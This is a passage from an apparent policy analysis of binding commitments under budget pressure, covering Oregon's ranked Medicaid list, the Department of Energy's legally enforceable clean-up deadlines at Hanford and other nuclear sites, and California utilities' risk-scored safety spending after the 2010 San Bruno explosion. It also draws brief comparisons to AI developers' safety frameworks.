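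The Independence Institute, a think tank critical of the list, complained that abortion now ranked 41st, above treatment for an ectopic pregnancy at 43rd, and accused interest groups of reordering the list to suit their politics. Oregon funded about 500 treatments, so it covered both, though their ranks may look odd. Only the order near the funding cutoff affected what patients received, and DiPrete and Coffman expected the 2006 revision to leave the unfunded treatments almost unchanged.

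### What the public contributed

The commission held 12 public hearings and surveyed 1,001 Oregonians by telephone about how badly various symptoms and limitations, such as shortness of breath or hearing loss, would affect their health. A civic group, Oregon Health Decisions, also ran about 50 community meetings to help people identify values they shared. A little over 1,000 people attended, most of whom worked in health care. Few were on Medicaid, so the people whose treatment was at stake had a small part in the discussion.

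It is hard to show that the meetings changed the rank of any particular treatment. DiPrete and Coffman write that the commission ordered its 17 categories mainly by public input, and the high ranks of maternity care and preventive care for children fit that account. But the meetings produced general values that the commissioners had to interpret, and the five doctors and one nurse on the commission might have put maternity care near the top anyway. The clearest change was the commissioners' rejection of the 1990 ranking, which came from their own reaction to it.

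The telephone survey had a more definite role and was easier to criticize because it supplied numbers for estimating a treatment's benefit.

### The objection under disability law

Oregon needed federal permission to use the list, and in August 1992 the administration of President George H. W. Bush refused it. Lawyers at the Department of Health and Human Services thought the ranking conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. They worried that the people surveyed might have been biased against those with disabilities.

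For example, suppose two patients will die without treatment. With treatment, one would recover fully (a quality of life of 1) and the other would survive but need a wheelchair. If the people surveyed rate life in a wheelchair at 0.6, saving the second patient counts for 40 per cent less than saving the first. Many of those people have never used a wheelchair and may think it worse than wheelchair users do. The 1991 categories raised a similar problem, although they didn't rely on a survey, because the commission ranked saving a life with full recovery two places above saving a life without full recovery.

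Federal officials made Oregon remove everything it had taken from the survey. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the officials would accept only two objective factors, prevention of death and cost. The commissioners did not think they had been biased but agreed to revise the list so that the Medicaid expansion could go ahead. With so few measures allowed, they relied more on their own judgement, and they say this brought many of the public's values back into the ranking. If so, the officials removed the only public input that anyone could trace and left the commissioners free to apply other public input as they saw fit. The Clinton administration approved the plan, which started on 1 February 1994.

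### How far the line moved

Legislators had to set the funding line every two years. The line numbers don't reliably show how much legislators cut, because the commission split and merged items whenever it revised the list.

| List | Items funded | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 587 of 709 | 83% |
| 1999 | 574 of 743 | 77% |
| 2006–07 | 530 of 710 | 75% |
| 2008–09 | 503 of 680 | 74% |
| 2009–11, as proposed | 502 of 679 | 74% |
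| 2012–13 | 498 of 692 | 72% |
| 2026 | 470 of 641 | 73% |

Patients kept roughly the same benefits between 2006 and 2011, even though the line appears to have moved from 530 to 502. Officials matched each new position to the old one, as the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2009 Health Services Commission Biennial Report Released* (2009) did for the last step. The earlier fall from 83 to 75 per cent suggests real cuts but doesn't measure them.

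The Oregon Health Authority, which runs the state's Medicaid programme, says that legislators used to move the line up or down according to the budget. Federal rules always limited their choices, because states must provide certain services in adequate amounts. Oregon could refuse some of these services only under a waiver, an exemption that federal officials had to renew. Around 2000 the state asked permission to move the line just ten places up the list. In 2007 DiPrete and Coffman described the federal government as reluctant to allow benefit cuts when revenue fell.

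In 2012 federal officials stopped allowing Oregon to move the list's funding line in any way that would reduce benefits. Sandoe's *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups* (2025) quotes the terms, which defined the line by the conditions on either side of it, chronic sinusitis and a group of eye disorders. This prevented the state from getting around the rule by renumbering the list. Legislators could still fund more treatments, but they could no longer use the list to save money.

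The ban on reordering was more successful. DiPrete and Coffman reported that legislators had accepted the commission's independence. The statute also limits the commission, which may change the list between its two-yearly reports only for reasons such as new medical technology or new evidence about outcomes. If adding a service would otherwise mean dropping another, the commission has to ask legislators for the money (Oregon Revised Statutes, *Prioritized list of health services*).

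### People lost their insurance in 2003

The hardest test came in the recession of the early 2000s. By then Oregon had two benefit packages. Patients whom federal law required the state to cover received OHP Plus, which was based on the list. Adults who had gained insurance through the expansion received a smaller package, OHP Standard.

In February 2003 the state raised premiums for Standard and shut out for six months anyone who missed a payment. The next month it stopped paying for Standard patients' dental care and their treatment for mental illness and addiction. Enrolment in Standard fell from roughly 100,000 to about half that during the year. The 1989 policy was meant to prevent people from losing insurance in this way. Those who did lost coverage for every treatment on the list, including the highest-ranked.

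DiPrete and Coffman blame the federal government, which wouldn't let Oregon cut benefits and so forced it to cut eligibility and payments to doctors. That explains why the state looked elsewhere for savings, but Oregon still chose to make the premium rules so strict.

Even if legislators had been free to move the funding line, they could not have saved much by doing so. DiPrete and Coffman cite an actuary's estimate that the unfunded quarter of the list would have accounted for only about a tenth of the cost of funding everything. Many expensive treatments ranked high on the list. The state also paid for any tests a doctor needed to make a diagnosis, whether or not it covered the treatment. Just above line 530 were some serious but treatable conditions, and patients this poor could not have paid for treatment themselves.

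The federal contribution reduces such savings further. At a matching rate of 59 per cent, the state saves $41 of its own money for every $100 of care it cuts.

### Treating patients below the line

Oregon allowed doctors some exceptions. Allergy shots for hay fever were below the line, but the state would pay for them if the patient also had asthma, because treating the hay fever would help the asthma. The patient's health plan or the state had to approve each exception, and a patient could appeal a refusal.

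When a patient had several complaints, some doctors recorded one above the funding line to get treatment for another below it. They also treated patients during diagnostic visits, which the state always paid for. This resembles how federal managers hid optional work in their top-ranked packages to protect their budgets, although the doctors were usually trying to help a patient.

Generous diagnoses are hard to police because they look the same in the records as honest ones. If a hay fever patient wheezes occasionally, one careful doctor might diagnose asthma and another might not. Generous diagnoses also distort the costs behind the list, since the actuary will count some hay fever treatment as treatment for asthma.

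Nobody appears to have counted how often this happened. DiPrete and Coffman say doctors gradually changed their practice to fit the list, which may be true of most doctors. Most patients belonged to managed-care plans, which usually received a fixed sum for each member and so had a reason to refuse treatments they didn't have to provide.

### Whether Oregon rationed care

In 1999 the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs, Theodore Marmor and Jonathan Oberlander argued that the list had led to very little rationing. The state excluded few services, most of them of marginal value, and many patients received them anyway. Medicaid's benefits were more generous than before the reform, even for transplants, which had started the dispute. State administrators estimated that the list saved 2 per cent of total spending in its first five years. Oregon paid for the expansion mainly through a cigarette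 tax and by moving patients into managed care.

The three scholars called it a political paradox that the more publicly a government decides which care to refuse, the harder it becomes to refuse any. A legislator who quietly trims a hospital budget leaves doctors to decide who waits, but one who moves the funding line on a published list has to name the treatments that patients will lose.

Later estimates support them on cost. In 2026 Oregon had to prepare to pay for medically necessary treatments that it had refused only because they were below the line. Wilson (2026), in *Notice of Intent*, estimated that these would add 0.7 per cent to the rates the state pays its health plans. This is less than the actuary's estimate of a tenth because many unfunded items do not meet the state's definition of medical necessity, so Oregon can still refuse them.

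But a small total can include a serious loss for some patients. *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)* (Hathi and Sandoe, 2026) includes physical therapy for chronic pelvic pain and surgery for diabetic foot ulcers among the treatments that Oregon planned to start covering. Such an ulcer can lead to an amputation if untreated, so not every treatment below the line is marginal.

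Defenders of the list reply that it won support for wider coverage by showing voters that the state would limit what it bought. The share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 17 per cent in 1992 to 11 per cent in 1997. DiPrete and Coffman credit the list with extending coverage to about 1.5 million people, but elsewhere in their history they give that figure as the number ever covered under the list, which would include people who qualified under the old rules.

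Jacobs, Marmor and Oberlander partly agreed, because they thought the public process had helped build support for the expansion and the taxes that paid for it. Nobody can say whether legislators would have passed the expansion without the list, because they voted on the two together. A growing economy also helped reduce the number of uninsured people. Any support the list had won did not protect the adults on OHP Standard in 2003.

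### The end of the ranking

In 2022 federal officials renewed Oregon's waiver on condition that, by 1 January 2027, the state phase out the part that allowed the list. The state first presented this as a step forward for the list. In *Prioritized List of Health Services Moves from Waiver to State Plan Authority* (2022), the Oregon Health Authority said that after 28 years the process no longer needed testing, and that the list would continue under the state plan, the ordinary agreement that governs each state's Medicaid programme. But in its *Benefit Update Project Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the agency said that Oregon had to "transition away" from the list.

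The state's Medicaid director, Emma Sandoe, asked federal officials in December 2025 whether Oregon could move the list into the state plan. They replied that it couldn't, and that the state and its health plans could no longer refuse care because a treatment fell below the line. Oregon may still use the list's clinical criteria to judge whether a patient needs a treatment. Hathi and Sandoe told legislators that the list would keep its name and its pairs of conditions and treatments but lose its ranking and its funding line. The line already mattered less because the state had been required since 2023 to pay for all medically necessary care for patients under 21.

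A 2026 bill would originally have removed the list from state law, but a revised version would have removed only its ranking and funding line. The bill failed in February after Kitzhaber and the health plans opposed it. They argued that Oregon could settle its differences with the federal government without changing the statute, according to Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan “Is Dead,” Sponsor Says* (2026). The Oregon Health Authority said it would make the changes by administrative rule. In the terms used for AI developers' commitments, the list had the firmest grade of binding, a statute, which is still in force. But the federal government pays more than half the cost, and Hathi and Sandoe warned that Oregon could lose federal money if it kept using the list to decide what to cover.

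Wilson planned to submit the necessary changes to the state plan by 1 October, which would give federal officials 90 days to review them. Federal approval does not appear to have been announced by early December 2026.

### The shortage of 2026

Oregon faced its next budget shortage while officials were dismantling the list. Health costs were rising, and in 2025 Congress had passed the steepest cuts to Medicaid in the programme's history. The state expected a gap of $421 million in its budget for 2027 to 2029, and about twice that in the following two years. Governor Tina Kotek asked 18 advisers for options.

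KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026) reports that the advisers produced more than 40 options but could not agree on which to choose. Ending dental care for adults would save almost $88 million, but the advisers feared that patients would go to emergency rooms instead. Limiting visits for some services would save about $55 million. The option with the most support was a 2 per cent cut across the Oregon Health Authority's Medicaid spending, worth $168 million. Oregon had ranked treatments for three decades, but this cut required no ranking. Bruce Goldberg, who helped to lead the group, said that a dozen or more separate changes would be very difficult to administer.

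Unlike the commission of 1990, the advisers met in private, every two weeks for six months. The public learned what they discussed only because reporters obtained the notes through a records request.

One part of the 1989 policy survived. KLCC's *Oregon is hundreds of millions short in Medicaid funding* (2026) reports that Kotek told the group her priority was to keep people enrolled, and that her staff suggested looking first at benefits and administrative costs and only then at doctors' pay. This is a sort of priority ranking, and it puts last the kind of cut Oregon made in 2003, but no law requires the governor or the legislature to follow it.

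Kotek's budget proposal of 1 December kept both eligibility and benefits. By then her budget document put the loss from the federal cuts at $833 million for the same two years, partly offset by a higher federal matching rate. She proposed saving money by leaving out some pay increases for providers, and the state will consider limits on how often patients can use certain services (Jefferson Public Radio, *Housing, schools and the economy lead the way*, 2026). Legislators begin work on the budget on 19 January 2027, less than three weeks after Oregon's deadline to stop using the funding line.

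## Clean-up of US nuclear weapons sites

At US nuclear weapons sites, the clean-up deadlines and the funding are decided separately, whereas Oregon's legislators both made the rules for their ranked list and voted the money for it. The Department of Energy (DOE) signs agreements with states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that set legally enforceable deadlines for cleaning up radioactive and chemical waste, some of them decades away. Congress then decides each year how much DOE may spend. If Congress approves too little money, DOE may have to miss a deadline that others can enforce.

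### Hanford's deadlines and the annual budget

Hanford, a site in Washington State that made plutonium for nuclear weapons, holds most of DOE's high-level radioactive waste in underground tanks. Until the mid-1980s DOE maintained that it could regulate its own environmental conduct, but it lost that argument in court. In May 1989 it signed the Tri-Party Agreement with EPA and the state's Department of Ecology. According to GAO's *Waste Cleanup* (2002), by the end of 2001 the agreement contained 951 milestones (tasks with a due date) and covered nearly all the work planned at Hanford for the next 70 years.

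DOE's clean-up commitments are firmer than an AI developer's safety framework, which the company can change on its own. DOE needs its regulators' consent to change a deadline, and they can penalise it for missing one. But the state officials who enforce the deadlines have no say over the federal budget, and a federal agency cannot legally spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated.

Congress doesn't see how much it would cost to meet the clean-up deadlines. Each site estimates what it needs to meet them, and an executive order directs agencies to request enough money to comply with pollution rules. Headquarters officials then adjust the estimates to fit national priorities. GAO found that the president's budget typically described the request as enough to comply substantially with the agreements, without giving the amount needed to comply. Members of Congress who voted for less could not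 tell from the budget which deadlines they were putting at risk.

### A formula for ranking clean-up

DOE's first five-year clean-up plan, in 1989, sorted work into four categories. Work to prevent harm in the near future came first, then work required by signed agreements, then work to meet other legal requirements, and finally work that was merely desirable. This interim scheme could not show whether a million dollars would do more good at Hanford or in South Carolina. DOE therefore began to develop a mathematical tool, the Environmental Restoration Priority System (ERPS), which the National Research Council's *Ranking Hazardous-Waste Sites for Remedial Action* (1994) describes in detail.

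Each site first identified emergencies and other urgent work for immediate funding. It then grouped its activities into at least three "budget cases", ranging from the minimum it needed to the most it could carry out in a year. These cases were much like the decision packages of zero-based budgeting.

Staff scored each case, usually from 1 (good) to 7 (very bad), on the problems that would remain. For health risk, they estimated what share of the danger the work would address and how much of that share it would remove. If a case addressed three-quarters of the danger and removed 80 per cent of that, it would cut the risk by 60 per cent. Each point on the scale for individual risk stood for a tenfold difference in the chance of serious harm, so a 60 per cent cut would lower the score by only about 0.4. The tool converted the scores back into amounts of harm, multiplied them by weights and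 added them up. DOE used these weights in a pilot test in 1990:

| Objective | Weight | Value in money |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce health risks | 36% | $5 million for each serious health effect |
| Reduce uncertainty | 32% | Derived from the health and cost figures |
| Reduce environmental risks | 13% | $400 million to remove the worst score |
| Avoid social and economic harm | 9.5% | $300 million to remove the worst score |
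| Comply with regulations | 9.5% | $300 million to remove the worst score |

Serious health effects included early deaths and disabling birth defects. At these values, DOE would pay as much to remove the worst regulatory score as to prevent 60 such effects.

Almost a third of the weight went to reducing uncertainty, which made sense because the department often did not know how much waste a site contained or how dangerous it was. Surveys remove no waste, so they would never get funding under a formula that counted only risk reduction. Other choices were harder to defend, such as including public concern in the social score. A site scored 7 for public concern if it attracted frequent bad coverage on national news and large protests. By protesting, residents could in principle move their site above an equally polluted one where people kept quiet.

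The National Research Council's reviewers considered the tool comprehensive but noted that many of its inputs were subjective and that nobody had tested its scales against actual cases. They also expected the ranking to be very sensitive to the weights.

### Why DOE gave up the formula

States, tribes, environmental groups and EPA helped review DOE's tool, and the department invited public comments in 1991 and received 14. A technical panel called the method state of the art and thought it could help set priorities but should not determine the size of the clean-up budget. DOE nevertheless decided not to use it for the foreseeable future. Jenni, Merkhofer and Williams described in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 1995 how states and the public had rejected it.

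In April 1989 the governors of ten states had asked for a national system of priorities, but ERPS would have weakened the agreements that states were signing. The 1989 categories put these agreements ahead of everything except near-term harm, while the pilot weights gave compliance 9.5 per cent of the total. The tool also discounted a violation by 25 per cent for each year before it was likely to happen, so one expected in four years counted less than half as much as one expected now. Work to meet a state's signed deadlines could therefore lose funding to a site elsewhere in the country that scored better.

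The National Research Council's reviewers foresaw this conflict and could not tell how DOE would settle it. They suggested that ERPS could help by providing a more objective evaluation. That would work only if the states accepted its weights, and a state that already had an enforceable deadline had little to gain by accepting them.

### Sharing a shortfall

Another proposal came from the Federal Facilities Environmental Restoration Dialogue Committee, which brought together federal agencies, states, tribes, local governments, and environmental and community groups. Its *History of the FFERDC Process* explains that Congress was then debating whether to let states fine federal agencies. The agencies feared fines for missing deadlines when Congress had not given them enough money, and they wanted a system for setting priorities in such years.

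The committee published its first recommendations in 1993 and revised them in 1996. It wanted DOE, its regulators and local people to agree on priorities at each site early in the budget process, so that they would already know what to postpone if money ran short. They would rank activities, such as emptying a tank, weighing cost, legal duties, local culture and future land use as well as risk. They would set firm milestones for the next two budget years, looser ones for later years, and an end date for each project.

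The Federal Facilities Environmental Restoration Dialogue Committee (1996) recommended a "flexible fair share" for years when Congress provides too little money. Suppose three sites request 500, 300 and 200, and Congress provides 900 of the 1,000 total. Each site first loses a tenth of its request, leaving 450, 270 and 180. If the third site has a leaking tank that can't wait, DOE can then consult the regulators and move 20 to it from the other two. The committee complained that many people had misread the 1993 version as requiring every site to always lose the same percentage.

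Any rule based on requests rewards a site for asking for too much. If the first site had asked for 600, its starting share of the same 900 would have been about 491. The committee's safeguard was to use the original proportions only if DOE had consulted regulators and local people on the budget and had taken risk and the agreements into account. Regulators and local people might notice padding, but they also benefit from a larger request.

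Federal agencies adopted the committee's procedures more readily than its plan for sharing money. By 1996 more than 200 facilities had local advisory boards, including Hanford and ten other DOE sites. Agencies had also accepted most of the advice on early consultation, but the recommendations on funding shortfalls remained controversial. In 2013 DOE named the committee's final report as the basis for several of its processes, including the priority lists that sites draw up with early public involvement. The Environmental Council of the States (ECOS, 2018) also built on the report when it proposed ways to speed up the clean-up.

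The advisory boards can recommend priorities but cannot impose them. Under the committee's guidelines, an agency that rejects a board's advice should explain why. The committee acknowledged that local federal staff had strong incentives to show headquarters and Congress that their boards were a success, so it is hard to know how often the boards changed a decision.

### How well the deadlines held

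By December 2001 DOE had 70 agreements at 23 sites, with almost 7,200 milestones. It had completed 4,558 of them, about 80 per cent by the original date. Hanford did better than average, with 743 of 825 on time, while Savannah River in South Carolina had only 264 of 556 on time. DOE reported only 48 missed milestones across all the sites.

That number is so low because regulators usually agreed to move the date. DOE asked for 1,413 changes and got more than 93 per cent of them. If regulators extend a 1996 deadline to 1998 and then to 2001, and DOE finishes the work in 2001, the official count shows one milestone completed and none missed, although the work is five years late. Even the figure of 80 per cent is too favourable, because it leaves out unfinished tasks, including any whose dates have moved several times.

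A permit application also counts the same as an emptied tank. At the six largest sites, about 73 per cent of the 2,901 completed milestones were administrative, and roughly 780 were not. Much of the hardest work had not begun, and about two-thirds of the programme's estimated $220 billion cost would fall after 2006.

DOE's sites could also adjust what they said compliance would cost. For 2002 each one prepared an estimate for the budget it wanted and another for the budget it expected:

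| Site | Cost of compliance, desired budget | Cost of compliance, expected budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford (two offices) | $1,417 million | $951 million | −33% |
| Idaho Falls | $367 million | $314 million | −14% |
| Oak Ridge | $425 million | $406 million | −4% |
| Savannah River | $295 million | $288 million | −2% |

Hanford's estimate fell by a third although its legal obligations had not changed. Many milestones were years away, so managers could decide that less work was enough for now and postpone the rest. DOE officials worried that after several years of tight budgets, the postponed work would accumulate until they had to miss or renegotiate deadlines.

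Some delays were sensible. Regulators accepted later dates for part of a project to move 2,100 metric tons of spent nuclear fuel away from the Columbia River, after DOE proposed changes that would save money and reduce workers' risk of radiation exposure. DOE had to convince an outsider that it had a good reason, which is close to the kind of exit from a commitment that Schelling found difficult to design.

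The records do not show how many of the other delays had equally good reasons. In 2019 GAO criticised DOE for not analysing the root causes of missed and postponed milestones, and predicted that dates would keep slipping and costs would keep rising. ECOS (2017), which represents the states' environmental agencies, wrote that DOE had for many years budgeted less for clean-up than its commitments required, and that nearly every site had missed agreed milestones as a result. The states have an interest in this explanation because they want more federal money for the sites, but a link between low budgets and missed milestones is plausible, given how far Hanford's plans shrank with its expected budget.

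### Fines and a stronger threat

Regulators seldom punished DOE. Between 1988 and 2001 they took 13 enforcement actions, which cost the department about $1.8 million in payments and $4 million in other obligations, such as a $40,000 grant for chemical safety in schools near Rocky Flats in Colorado. DOE was spending at least $6 billion a year on clean-up, so the payments for the whole period equalled less than three hours of that spending.

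When DOE missed a July 2001 deadline to start building a waste treatment plant at Hanford, its regulators imposed a penalty of $5,000 for the first week and $10,000 for each week after that, or $515,000 for a full year. Schelling favoured small, repeated penalties like this, but the regulators promised to cancel the penalty if DOE met a new date at the end of 2002, and a federal department pays its fines with public money.

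Idaho had a more effective threat. In a court settlement, DOE had agreed to prepare about 15,000 barrels of radioactive waste and ship them out of the state by the end of 2002. If DOE missed the deadline, Idaho could stop it from bringing in spent nuclear fuel for storage, though DOE would pay no fine. The department's inspector general calculated that DOE could save about $66 million, or $4,400 a barrel, by waiting for a treatment plant that would reduce the volume of waste. But the plant would not open until March 2003 at the earliest, so DOE kept to the deadline and paid the higher price.

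### Whether deadlines protect the right work

Idaho's barrels support the main argument against legal deadlines, that they direct money to whatever is due rather than whatever is most dangerous. DOE's own reviewers concluded in 2002 that the agreements had not reduced risk as much as expected and had sometimes not focused on the highest risks. Each agreement covers one site and reflects local wishes, such as visible progress or lower upkeep costs for old buildings. Suppose $10 million would prevent two serious illnesses at one site and 20 at another. If only the first site has a deadline this year, DOE has a legal reason to spend the money there.

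To do better, DOE would need a national ranking that its staff and the states trusted. After ERPS, it tried risk scores in budget documents, then risk classes for projects, then risk profiles of whole sites, but by 2001 it had largely abandoned all three. A DOE-funded study blamed poor records, inconsistent scoring and a lack of confidence in the results among both DOE staff and local people. DOE instead gave each site a fairly steady sum every year. Savannah River, for example, received between $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion a year for five years. GAO found no evidence that the agreements had blocked DOE's earlier management reforms, so the deadlines are at most part of the reason DOE never moved money towards the worst risks.

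The states reply that their sites would lose funding without deadlines. Regulators at four large sites told GAO that they would extend a deadline because of technical problems but did not consider a lack of funds a valid excuse. Most said they would enforce the milestones if DOE cut their site's budget and then fell behind. The dialogue committee similarly feared that officials and Congress would take the flexible milestones it proposed to mean the end of legal pressure.

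As its next reform, DOE requested $800 million in 2002 for sites whose regulators agreed to faster clean-up. Part of that sum would come from the budgets of individual sites, so a state that refused to renegotiate could end up with less than before. At Hanford, the regulators signed a letter of intent to finish clean-up at least 35 years early. DOE expected the reform to save $50 billion across the country, but according to GAO, it had stopped citing that estimate by 2005.

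The evidence does not settle the dispute. Sites with agreements accounted for about 74 per cent of the projected costs, and the rest were mostly too small to show what would happen at Hanford without an agreement. Steady budgets may result from the deadlines or from the efforts of members of Congress who represent the sites.

Delay has become more expensive. Weapons Complex Monitor, a trade publication, reported that DOE's estimate of its remaining clean-up costs had risen by 40 per cent in a year, from $268 billion to $377 billion in 2018. Officials cited longer waste storage, newly discovered hazards, and accidents such as the partial collapse of a waste tunnel at Hanford in 2017.

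Congress had asked for priorities based on risk since 1993 and ordered another review in 2014, according to CRESP's *Oak Ridge Risk Review Project*. Yet GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2019) found that DOE had still not fully adopted a risk-based approach. The National Academies' *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Defense Environmental Cleanup Activities* (2022) argued for measuring outcomes, which, unlike counting milestones, would help DOE show Congress how a budget change would affect the clean-up.

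### Hanford in court

Washington State sued DOE in 2008, after the department fell behind on emptying Hanford's tanks and building the plant that would turn their contents into glass. They settled in 2010 with a consent decree, which a federal judge can enforce. It required the whole plant to be running by the end of 2022. DOE later warned that unsolved technical problems would make it miss several dates. In March 2016 Judge Rosanna Malouf Peterson amended the decree, extending the deadline for the whole plant to 2036.

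A court order could not make an unfinished design work, and the 14-year extension was longer than many that regulators had granted by negotiation. But DOE had to justify the delay in public to a judge who did not depend on its cooperation, and the court could enforce the new dates.

In April 2024, after four years of talks, the three parties to the 1989 agreement announced new terms for the tank waste, and they finalized them in early 2025. The terms kept 2033 as the start date for turning high-level waste into glass and committed DOE to emptying 22 tanks in the western part of the site by 2040. In October 2025 the plant began making glass from less radioactive waste. A news item published alongside Exchange Monitor's *GAO Offers Plan To Make Energy Dept. Cleanup More Risk-Based* reports that workers were preparing to empty the 25th of Hanford's 149 single-shell tanks, which have no second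 wall to contain a leak.

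## Safety spending by California's gas and electric utilities

California's gas and electric utilities charge customers for safety work that the state has approved, but they usually don't have to spend the money on that work. The Department of Energy was in nearly the opposite position, with legal deadlines for its clean-up work but no guarantee of money. After a pipeline exploded in 2010, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the utilities, began to watch more closely the difference between what customers paid for safety work and what the companies spent on it.

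### San Bruno and the spending audit

The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to northern and central California. KPBS reported that it exploded on 9 September 2010 in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring dozens and destroying 38 homes. The commission's safety staff hired an audit firm, Overland Consulting, to compare the amounts approved for PG&E's gas transmission and storage business with what the company had spent. Gary Harpster, who managed the audit, gave the results, with some corrections, in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012).

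| Spending, 1997–2010 | Approved | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation and maintenance | $1,021.0 million | $981.1 million | $39.9 million (4%) |
| Capital projects | $1,733.1 million | $1,616.5 million | $116.7 million (7%) |

The total shortfall was about $157 million over 14 years. PG&E operated nearly 5,700 miles of transmission pipeline, according to *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*, a page by the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA. The unspent money therefore came to roughly $2,000 per mile per year. Harpster also calculated that between 1999 and 2010 the business took in $435 million more than it needed to earn its authorised profit.

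PG&E disputed the shortfall. Its expert witness, Matthew O'Loughlin, calculated that the company had overspent by $19 million on operation and maintenance and by $262 million on capital projects. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, which summarizes the consulting firm's work for the same investigation, also reports that spending equalled or exceeded the approved amounts. The two sides disagreed largely about what the commission had approved, because for some years they had to infer the figures from settlements. O'Loughlin also included $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion in its 2010 operating costs, but Harpster did not.

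Both experts found the business very profitable. Harpster put its average return on shareholders' investment at 14.3 per cent and O'Loughlin at 14.6, while the commission had allowed between 10.6 and 11.4. PG&E went bankrupt in 2001, but by Harpster's figures this business spent more on capital projects than the commission had approved in both 2001 and 2002. Its capital spending fell furthest below the approved amount in 2004. A budget shortage therefore explains little of the underspending, and a regional monopoly faces less competitive pressure than an oil refiner or an AI developer. A simpler reason to spend less was that PG&E could keep much of the money it saved.

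The audit doesn't prove that the missing money would have prevented the San Bruno explosion, since PG&E might have spent it on other pipes. The commission's staff criticized the company's safety practices more directly, saying among other things that it had cut maintenance staff and preferred cheaper, less thorough pipeline inspections. In 2013 Overland also audited PG&E's smaller distribution pipes and found that the company had not done enough since the explosion to make up for earlier neglect. PG&E disputed some of these findings too and said it had recently spent more on improvements than it had received from customers.

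In April 2015 the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E, its largest ever against a utility, and required shareholders to pay all of it. ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion* breaks the penalty down into $850 million for gas transmission safety, a $300 million fine, $400 million in credits on customers' bills and about $50 million for other remedies. The total was about ten times the shortfall that Harpster had calculated, though the penalty covered PG&E's gas transmission practices in general. The $850 million was also reserved for safety work, unlike PG&E's ordinary maintenance budget, which the company could spend on other things.

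### Why approval did not bind the company

Every four years (formerly every three), the commission decides in a general rate case how much each of California's large utilities may collect from customers. Suppose it approves $100 million a year for maintenance and the utility spends $90 million. Customers still pay $100 million, and the utility normally keeps the $10 million difference each year until the next case. If it spends $110 million, shareholders normally pay the extra. This rewards a utility equally for saving money by working more efficiently or by leaving work undone.

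The commission said that a rate case "is not generally intended to set a specific budget" in a 2008 decision quoted by Southern California Edison (2026), the main electric utility around Los Angeles. In a 2020 decision, it added that a utility may have to redirect money quickly when events change. This policy is reasonable for storms and newly discovered faults, but it makes an approved safety budget much less binding than it looks. Although the commission can enforce its safety rules, the spending plan is closer to an internal policy that the company can amend.

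Capital projects work a little differently. Customers pay for a new tower in small annual amounts over its expected life, often decades, and those payments stop if the utility never builds it. Russell Archer, a regulatory lawyer at Edison, explained this to Petersen in *Edison neglected maintenance of its aging transmission lines* and added that state rules don't allow refunds for most unspent funds.

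The main exception is the balancing account, which tracks actual costs against approved ones. With a two-way account, the utility refunds what it doesn't spend and can recover extra costs from customers. With a one-way account, it also refunds unspent money, but the amount customers pay is capped. PG&E had 19 balancing accounts in 2024. These accounts prevent unspent money from going to shareholders, but they don't guarantee that a particular piece of work gets done, since one account can cover many programmes and managers can move funds among them.

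### Risk scores before each rate case

Before San Bruno, utilities chose safety work mainly on the judgment of their own experts. A commissioner, writing in Utility Dive, called this "something of a black box". In 2014 the CPUC therefore added two steps to the rate case. Each large utility must first file a Risk Assessment and Mitigation Phase report, which estimates its main risks and describes what it could do about them. After the case, it must report every year how its spending differed from the approved amounts.

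Consumer groups helped to design the scoring. In 2016 the commission adopted their approach for a trial, according to a timeline by Borden (2023), a consultant who has worked for one of the groups. It then approved a fuller version in December 2018 after the groups and utilities reached a settlement. The main calculation is short:

risk = likelihood of an event × its consequences

score = reduction in risk ÷ cost of the measure

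The original method combined deaths and injuries, service interruptions and financial losses into a single score, measured in points, and ranked safety measures by how many points of risk they removed per dollar. But the commission could not tell from these scores whether a measure was worth its cost, and could not easily compare utilities that built their scales differently.

In December 2022, the CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* replaced the points with dollars, using standard values for safety and for reliable gas and electricity. If a $10 million measure averts $15 million of expected harm, its ratio of benefit to cost is 1.5. Utilities originally called this the cost-benefit ratio, but the CPUC later renamed it the benefit-cost ratio because it divides the benefit by the cost.

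### Drones over San Diego

Drone inspection of power poles, a measure now before the commission, shows what such a score requires. San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) wants to raise customers' bills by 3.7 per cent, in large part to pay for its drone inspections. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom’s utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026) reports that a drone inspection costs $662 per pole, while other inspections cost between $3 and $18. SDG&E responds that drones can find safety problems at nearly ten times the rate of ground patrols.

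Suppose a ground patrol finds one problem per 100 poles and a drone finds ten. Each problem then costs $300 to $1,800 to find by patrol and $6,620 by drone. This comparison is unfair to the drone if the other nine problems can't be seen from the ground. Finding those nine costs about $650 more per pole inspected, or roughly $7,200 per additional problem.

Drones would find 90 extra problems on 1,000 poles, for an extra $650,000. If one in 100,000 such problems would otherwise start a fire that did $1 billion of damage, the inspections would avert $900,000 of expected harm, a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.4. If the chance were one in 200,000, the ratio would be 0.7 and the programme would not be worth its cost. The prices and the tenfold find rate are those reported for SDG&E's programme, and the other numbers are illustrative. The result can depend heavily on the probability of a fire, which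 is hard to measure because fires of this size are rare.

### How a utility could tilt the score

A utility that favoured the drones could make them look more worthwhile by using a high but defensible estimate of the chance that a fault starts a fire. The commission's standard dollar values limit how much the utility can adjust its estimate of a fire's consequences, but not of its likelihood.

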